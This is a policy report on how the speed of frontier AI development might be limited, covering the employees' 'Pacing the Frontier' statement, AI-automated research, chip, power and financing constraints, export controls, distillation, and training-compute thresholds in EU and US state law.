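# What Could Limit the Speed of Frontier AI Development: Instruments and Precedents

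## What it means to limit the speed of AI development

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. A small number of companies build these models, and their capabilities have grown so fast that many of the people building them now want a way to slow the growth. Pacing is the usual word for deliberately slowing this growth without necessarily stopping it. A pause would halt it for a fixed period or until some condition is met.

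In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,134 signatures at launch and later 1,386. The signatories wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said that governments and industry may need more time, but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

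The signatories are unusually senior and include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, and stresses that it does not call for a slowdown now. The signatories want a slowdown to be possible in case they need one. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added in a personal comment that the idea works only if countries act together, and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

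### What makes models more capable

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for estimating it for language models is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of word fragments in the training text, then by six. More training compute allows a bigger model, more text or more practice at solving problems, each of which tends to raise performance.

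Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and it rises as researchers find better methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Multiplied together, these gains are equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute. A rule that froze training compute would still leave the threefold gain. If capability rises approximately with the logarithm of compute times efficiency, progress would continue at about 44% of its old speed (log 3 divided by log 12).

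That calculation assumes that the search for better methods continues undisturbed. It might not, because researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, which use research compute. This is the computing capacity that a company uses to make models more capable, rather than to serve customers or do safety work. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing capacity, but *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026), a Reuters report, describes one exception. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. This figure is conservative because Anthropic counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work.

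The remaining input is labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides it into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). People used to do all of this work, but AI models now do a growing part of it, which raises the question of how much faster labour speeds up AI development overall.

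Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives a rough estimate of the overall speed-up. If labour takes up a share *p* of the time that progress requires, and labour becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). With labour at 60% of the time and a fivefold speed-up, progress goes about 1.9 times as fast. Even infinitely fast labour would give only 2.5 times, because experiments would still take as long as before. The real relationship is less strict, since faster researchers can also choose better experiments and waste less compute.

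Estimates of how much faster labour would speed up AI progress differ widely. Anthropic's staff estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times the one they observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this and offers a guess that labour about five times as fast would be enough. Much of the case for particular instruments depends on which estimate is right. A limit on research compute would slow progress substantially if compute is the main bottleneck, but if labour counts for more, automated researchers could keep progress fast on a fixed stock of chips.

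### Speed, level, release and spread

People use "slowing AI" for several aims. A limit on speed lengthens the time it takes to get from one level of capability to the next. A cap forbids models above a certain level but lets developers approach that level at any speed.

Delaying a public release is a different kind of limit, because the developer has already built the model and its staff may be using it to build the next one. Anthropic's employees, for example, had access to Claude Mythos Preview before its release. A government that only delayed the release of such a model might protect the public from misuse without slowing the growth of capabilities. Outsiders would also see less of that growth.

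Governments and companies also try to slow the spread of capabilities to others, using export controls and tighter security. When this works, it widens the leader's advantage. It does not directly affect the leader's own speed, although a wider lead might make the leader more willing to slow down.

### Measuring the speed

Measuring the speed of AI progress requires a scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used scale from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark equals σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates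 C, D and α by finding the values that best fit the results of many models on many benchmarks.

The best score on this index grew almost twice as fast in roughly 2024 and 2025 as in the two years before, with the pace changing in April 2024. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Growth in time horizons also sped up, by about 40%, in October 2024.

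Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures and checking how well each curve predicted later data. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, best described by a pair of straight lines, with a trend two to three times steeper for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The fourth measure, built from an unusual programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. Progress in other areas may have been slower.

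Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection. "Twice as fast" makes sense only if a point on the scale always stands for the same amount of capability, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of heat. Lewis argues that no AI scale has this property. The spacing of Epoch's index follows from the choice of S-shaped curve and the assumption that the same shape fits every benchmark. People also design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the models. Lewis thinks this could explain why two measures both showed faster progress in 2024. Time horizons have the same problem. If hours of work were proportional to capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would exceed all previous progress in AI.

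Other measures also have problems. Pretraining loss tracks how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it leaves out everything the model learns later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) gives this as one reason for caution about using pretraining loss to set limits. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills most useful for AI research are becoming harder to test.

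Lewis is probably right about the units, but he accepts that the scales usually rank models in the right order. That is enough to measure a delay in months, meaning how much later the frontier reaches a named level of performance than it would have without the limit. Delay is the most useful measure of a speed limit, though the date without the limit always has to be estimated. A law that allowed only a set number of index points of progress a year would be much harder to justify, because it would rely on the units.

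### AI models that build AI models

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, in the extreme case without human involvement. Skilled researchers are scarce and take years to train, which has always held progress back, but a company can run as many copies of a model as its compute allows. Anthropic expects that if AI systems designed their successors unaided, the pace of progress would depend entirely on compute and on how quickly those systems found new efficiencies.

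Nobody has reported reaching that point, but partial automation is well under way. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic considers this almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. Results on fixed tasks are more informative. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

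AI models are weaker at choosing what to work on. Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments when a colleague had taken a research session in the wrong direction, then asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the person's own choice was good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

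In September Anthropic began publishing regular figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March by Soni's account. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, and the company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of coding and experiments.

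All these numbers come from companies' reports about themselves. The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the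 reasoning.

The result is more striking given METR's baseline, which ran from March 2024 to October 2025 according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Epoch AI had already found faster growth during most of that period, so progress at Anthropic, at least, seems to have accelerated a second time. The size of this second acceleration is uncertain, but there is much less doubt that progress sped up. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year, which is a problem for any instrument that would take several years to set up.

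### Five questions for any instrument

In this report, an instrument is anything that someone could use to slow the growth of AI capabilities, such as a law, a treaty, a control on chips or a company's promise. Five questions cover most of the differences between these instruments.

1. Which input does it restrict?
2. Whom does it cover?
3. How would anyone notice a breach?
4. What follows a breach?
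5. How long does the effect last?

Which input is limited determines what developers can substitute for it. A company barred from using more training compute can put more effort into better methods, and a shortage of human researchers will matter less as models take over their work.

Anthropic judges that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which company leads. A meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Verification is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips and data centres involved have many ordinary uses.

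Detecting a breach achieves little if no penalty follows. A developer that carries on while its rivals wait could take the lead, and a modest fine would be small compared with that advantage. The penalty has to outweigh the advantage or come early enough to remove it.

The delay a limit causes is easy to misjudge because of rebound, the faster progress that can follow when the limit ends and developers use the compute or ideas they accumulated during it. A one-year halt might delay a given level of capability by a year, or by only a few months if chips accumulate during the halt and developers then train on a larger scale. Someone also has to decide what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

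### Two versions of the claim

The employees' claim that the tools are missing has a weak form and a strong one. The weak form is that nothing now in place limits the speed of frontier AI development. One working counterexample would refute it, but the employees wrote of pacing "deliberately" and across the whole frontier, so the limit would have to be intentional and cover all frontier developers. An unintended chip shortage would not count even if it slowed every developer, and neither would restraint by a single company while its competitors carried on.

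The strong form of the claim is that nothing could limit the speed, because developers would find a way around any rule or because rival companies and governments would never adopt one and keep to it. The signatories did not assert this, and their request that a government help develop such tools would make little sense if the tools could not exist. Refuting the strong claim would require good answers to all five questions and some reason, probably from the history of other technologies, to think that competing states would accept a limit and keep to it.

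Anthropic does not consider a verified slowdown impossible in principle, and cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. But such regimes took decades to build, and the company doubts there will be that much time with AI. The tools could therefore arrive too late to be useful even if the strong form is false.

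## Shortages and controls of chips, electricity and money

AI developers already face limits that nobody set deliberately. They want more chips than factories can make and more electricity than many grids can deliver, and they borrow heavily to pay for both. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. Growth in 2023 was unusually fast because ChatGPT's success set off a rush to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip. Even at the slower rate, new capacity doubles about every nine months.

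### Chips are the scarcest input

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, has good reason to work out whether chips, electricity or money will run short first, because its new factories would stand idle if customers could not power or pay for their chips. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) reports that the company told investors in October 2026 that demand exceeded supply, even after allowing for electricity, data centre construction and customers' finances. TSMC had sent a team to the United States to check on power and building sites, and it expected supply to be even tighter in 2027. Nvidia also expects a shortage. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that its production could fall about $100 billion short of customer demand next year. Both companies benefit from an impression of scarcity, but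 TSMC is backing its forecast with $60–64 billion of investment in 2026.

New factories will not increase the chip supply soon. A factory that TSMC has just added to its plans should start production in the first half of 2028, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year. AI computing power can grow much faster because designers get more computation out of each silicon wafer, and because manufacturers can shift wafers to AI from phones and other products. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025.

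The leading AI developers can take chips away from other users in much the same way. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power were using less than half of what was in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for the world. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

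So a general shortage takes time to slow frontier developers, because they can first take a larger share of the world's compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than everyone else double their share in 2.5 years and hold about 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only about as fast as the world's total. To keep growing fourfold a year, they would need investment in chips and data centres to more than double annually from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the whole economy. For now, the shortage partly affects customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes Anthropic's paying users hitting usage limits and outages.

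### Electricity and money

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. The data firm Sightline Climate estimates that up to half of the data centre projects due in 2026 could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Builders had not visibly started work on as much as 11 gigawatts of that capacity by February, although construction usually takes 12 to 18 months. The press then spread a stronger claim, that half of US capacity for 2026 was delayed or cancelled. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) disputes that claim and recommends checking the filings for each project instead.

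Connecting a data centre to the grid can take much longer than constructing it. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the utility that serves the cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, warned developers of large sites that they might wait up to seven years. Developers can avoid the wait by generating their own power, usually with gas turbines. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites still go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Electricity affects where companies build and what they pay, but it has not stopped the largest projects.

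Sources disagree more about money. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for the near term, after tracing how Anthropic financed an expansion it announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion, of which about $15 billion went to five data centre projects and $34.5 billion to buying Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic leases. Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs are sold, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

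That is good evidence that lenders were willing in early 2026, but weaker evidence about 2027, because it concerns one fast-growing borrower backed by rich suppliers. Epoch AI also projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, making them more dependent on borrowing. In October, Asian chip shares fell sharply on worries about interest rates, financing and, as 박 notes, talk of pacing AI development. A credit crisis could slow every developer at once, but no government would choose one to pace AI, and nobody could control how long it lasted.

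### Local moratoriums on data centres

Many American towns and counties have blocked data centres, though mostly because of electricity, water and noise rather than what AI models can do. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that a research group affiliated with the University of Virginia had reviewed more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states by early November 2026. The group counted 73 passed in June, 66 in July, 57 in August and 28 in September. The most common length is one year, but councils can extend a moratorium, as Edmond, Oklahoma, recently did until June 2027.

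Voters favoured tighter control of data centres in 46 of 47 local ballot measures decided by 4 November, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). New York has introduced the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centres, but *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found governors and lawmakers elsewhere hesitant to follow.

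Local bans on data centers have stopped very little construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed the projects one by one and found that developers were planning about 21 gigawatts in areas with moratoriums, but only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). The rest were mostly unaffected because the moratorium did not apply to their site, permit or timeline. For example, a developer that already has its permit can usually continue.

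SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. Even if all of the delayed capacity had been due that year, the loss would be about 6%. With capacity doubling every nine or ten months, that is less than one month's growth. The count leaves out a pause in Texas, so the real figure could be higher. It also cannot include projects that developers never proposed. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) finds that governments increasingly act before any developer has applied.

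It is harder to tell whether the bans have caused projects to move. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) shows that most bans are in metropolitan areas, while most new facilities are going to rural ones. Developers may be avoiding the bans, but they also choose rural areas for cheap land and power. Either way, as long as chips are scarcer than sites, blocking a site mostly changes where the chips are installed.

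### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia and the other designers leave manufacturing to specialists. The first step is lithography, in which a machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and it relies on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. *Building the Pause Button*, a guide to the supply chain by the campaign group PauseAI, puts the price of a machine at about $200 million.

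The next step is fabrication, which repeats lithography and other processes many times to build up the layers of the circuit. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. A modern factory costs $10–20 billion, according to PauseAI. The finished processor then needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that can supply it with data fast enough. Three companies make this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The last step is advanced packaging, which mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon full of very short connections. TSMC does most of this packaging too.

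Few firms do each step of chip production because the fixed costs are enormous and much of the skill comes from practice. A manufacturer learns over years of production how to reduce the share of defective chips. A newcomer would have to spend billions to make a product that was at first worse and more expensive, so customers would have little reason to buy it.

Shortages move from one part of the chip supply chain to another. In late 2024, packaging limited production until TSMC roughly doubled its packaging capacity within a year. Memory then ran short, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) projects that this shortage will last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Advanced wafers may run short next, because newer AI chips need the same factories as chips for the latest phones. Each shortage raises prices,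 which gives suppliers a reason to add the capacity that would end it.

### Export controls

The same concentration lets a few governments decide who gets chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most capable AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules cover many foreign products that depend on American technology, so they also apply to TSMC's factories. The Netherlands has never licensed ASML to sell EUV machines to China, and in 2023 both it and Japan restricted some less advanced equipment. The United States added high-bandwidth memory to its restrictions in December 2024. Controls have sometimes loosened, as in January 2026, when the US Commerce Department began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip, case by case, while still barring newer generations.

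Chinese companies have got around the rules in several ways, including stockpiling and smuggling. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before the new restrictions took effect. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That is under 1% of the world's stock but plenty for a single developer, given that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips.

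China also makes its own AI chips. Its largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, produces them with older lithography machines, but many come out defective. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Counting domestic production, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, and 72% in the United States.

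Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. A rough calculation gives a similar lag. If chips provide 2.5 times as much compute each year and better methods make it three times as productive, the rate used as an illustration earlier, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. A country with the same methods but a seventh of the chips would then be about a year behind. Neither figure isolates the effect of the controls, because American companies would probably have bought more chips even without them, and Chinese developers have made up some of the difference by learning from American models.

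The calculation also shows that a chip gap has little to do with how fast a country advances. If both countries' chip stocks grow at the same rate, the follower stays a year behind but advances as fast as the leader. The controls slow the follower's growth only while the gap is widening.

Export controls on chips take nothing away from the leader, and may even have helped it a little. When the United States cut Chinese buyers off from high-bandwidth memory, the four big American chip designers were short of it, and in the second half of 2025 they bought nearly the entire supply. The US government did use export controls against a leader in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw two models, but those controls limited access to finished models and did not affect Anthropic's chips.

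### Distillation and the lesson of encryption

A developer without enough chips can still learn from a rival's stronger model through distillation, which means sending that model many questions and training its own model on the answers. This costs much less than working out how to produce such answers itself. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale.

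Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it in talks with the United States as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Public evidence cannot settle how much it contributed, because a count of the questions sent to an American model would show that copying took place, but not how good the Chinese model would have been without it.

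The US government has tried before to control something that people can copy. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could easily export mass-market programs only if the programs used short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about a trillion, so a computer can find the right one by trying them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used this method to break a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days. The version Netscape sold in the United States used 128-bit keys, which have 2^88 times as many possible values.

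US export rules could not keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP appeared in 1991 and soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. Supporters later printed the program's source code as a book, which was legal to export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions. The rules did leave ordinary users abroad with weak encryption in their browsers for much of the decade, although anyone determined could get something stronger.

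Hardware controls have held up better than the encryption rules because chips can't be downloaded. A country with the complete design of an Nvidia processor still needs EUV machines, or a costly substitute, to make it in quantity. Model weights (a trained model's parameters) and research methods are much more like PGP, because a single leak can spread them everywhere. Distillation falls in between because it requires continued access to the stronger model, so a company can close suspicious accounts or keep its best model for internal use. Either step would slow the followers while the company's own researchers continued their work.

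### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

Critics argue that chip controls backfire by forcing developers to find better methods. Their usual example is DeepSeek, which trained its December 2024 model, V3, on H800 chips. Nvidia had designed these chips with slower connections to comply with the 2022 rules. DeepSeek's engineers wrote code that kept the chips computing while data moved between them, did much of the arithmetic at lower precision, and built a model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each word fragment. They estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments.

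Some of this work was clearly a response to the restrictions, since a company with fast connections has less reason to write code for slow ones. But lower precision and partly active models save money for everyone, and American companies short of chips have the same incentive to use them. DeepSeek also published its methods, so a rival with seven times as many chips could adopt them and keep most of its advantage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, which suggests that scarcity had not been good for it.

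Scarcity probably redirects research towards efficiency, and the gains make up for part of the lost hardware. They are much less likely to make up for all of it, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The effect would matter more if a limit applied to the leaders, who have more researchers and better models to help them. The next section covers how fast efficiency grows, which determines how quickly any limit on training compute becomes outdated.

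### Halting chip production

A hardware control could affect the leaders if it stopped production of new AI chips for everyone. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a worldwide moratorium of this kind. Only a few dozen factories make the most advanced chips, and these are large, expensive and fragile. Rival states could use satellite images and electricity use to confirm that a factory had shut down, which is easier than checking how billions of dollars' worth of existing chips are being used. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for verifying a shutdown as ready. PauseAI argues that in some ways a pause button already exists, because ASML's chipmaking machines have remote kill switches.

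Barnett and colleagues suggest that such a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without rules for existing chips or research. That now seems too optimistic. If chip production had stopped at the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could still have raised their share of the world's AI compute from about 20% to 80% by outbidding other users. This fourfold increase would have given them one more year of growth at their recent pace, and better methods would bring further gains. The moratorium would cause a long delay only if dangerous models needed far more compute than already exists. Barnett and colleagues do stress that its effect depends on how early governments act.

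Closing advanced factories would also stop the supply of chips for phones and ordinary computers, which used most of those factories' wafers in 2025. Halting only high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging looks more practical. Both go almost entirely to AI chips, so governments could stop them without affecting most other electronics, and four companies make nearly all of both. Designers would then try to build AI chips with ordinary memory, and these chips would be slower but might still be useful. South Korea, Taiwan and the United States would all have to agree to the halt, while memory and AI chips are among their most profitable products.

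## Thresholds based on training compute and other measures

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. Several governments have written one into law. Chip shortages and local bans slow AI development only by accident, if at all, but a government could use a threshold to slow it deliberately, by forbidding larger training runs and raising the threshold gradually. No existing law does this, and recent evidence suggests that such a ban would restrict developers much less than legislators once expected.

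### How to count training compute

The rule of thumb given earlier multiplies a model's parameters by the tokens (words or fragments of words) in its training text, then by six. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute is therefore about

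C ≈ 6 × N × D

The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act include worked examples. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes one for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 operations (6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12). For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only the active ones count. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

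Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's top speed and the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. In another of the Commission's examples, training took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, the chips would have done about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. The Commission's figure is 6.5 × 10^23, so they must have run at about half their top speed.

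The compute needed for reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage in which a model practises on problems and learns from its scores, is harder to estimate in advance. This is because the model generates much of its own training material, and developers often decide how long to continue by watching the results.

### What the laws require

Under the EU's AI Act, a model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks and keep records of how it estimated the compute, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The provider must then assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model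 below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as the size of its training data, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, release a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Smaller developers above the threshold have a lighter reporting duty. The law also protects employees who report violations.

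New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10^26 threshold, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. From 1 January 2027, the act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day and, from 2028, will also require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. No state had required this before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

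All of these are duties to report, test or publish. A large company that trains a model with 10^28 operations must produce the same kinds of document under California's law as one that uses slightly more than 10^26, and it can train the next model as soon as it likes. This was deliberate. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to build evidence for future regulation "without freezing a technology" of great economic importance. The laws may help a government decide when to slow development, but they give it no means of doing so.

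### How a fixed threshold ages

Better methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute requirement falls by a factor of ten in about 15 months. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even the EU's threshold.

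The same growth would weaken an outright cap. In the example at the start of this report, efficiency grew threefold a year, and a complete freeze on training compute slowed progress to about 44% of its old speed. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, the freeze would slow progress only to about 56% (log 6 divided by log 24).

The true figure may be somewhat lower, because many improvements work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It calculates that its old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so it reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3. But if it had tried the new methods with only 10^25 operations, the gain might have been 2.5, which is what a developer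 held at fixed compute would get. Davidson expects the difference to be modest in practice, since companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs do not grow much between measurements.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, and some far less. They included models that had advanced the frontier. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

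Outsiders had assumed much larger training runs. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs and put leading models at around 10^27, a hundred times higher (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Anthropic had also expected to need more. In March 2025 it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger (note quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025).

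The models that matter most may still exceed the American thresholds. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that several versions of Claude Opus fell below 10^26 while the stronger Mythos and Fable models exceeded it. He thinks a larger model planned for 2027 might take about 1.5 × 10^27. If he is right, the thresholds still cover Anthropic's best models.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could soon stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations, even if nothing limited the pace of its research. If he is right, a cap at that level would have almost no effect on the speed of development. Compute would still matter a great deal because developers need it for experiments and for generating training data, but a cap on individual training runs would not restrict those uses.

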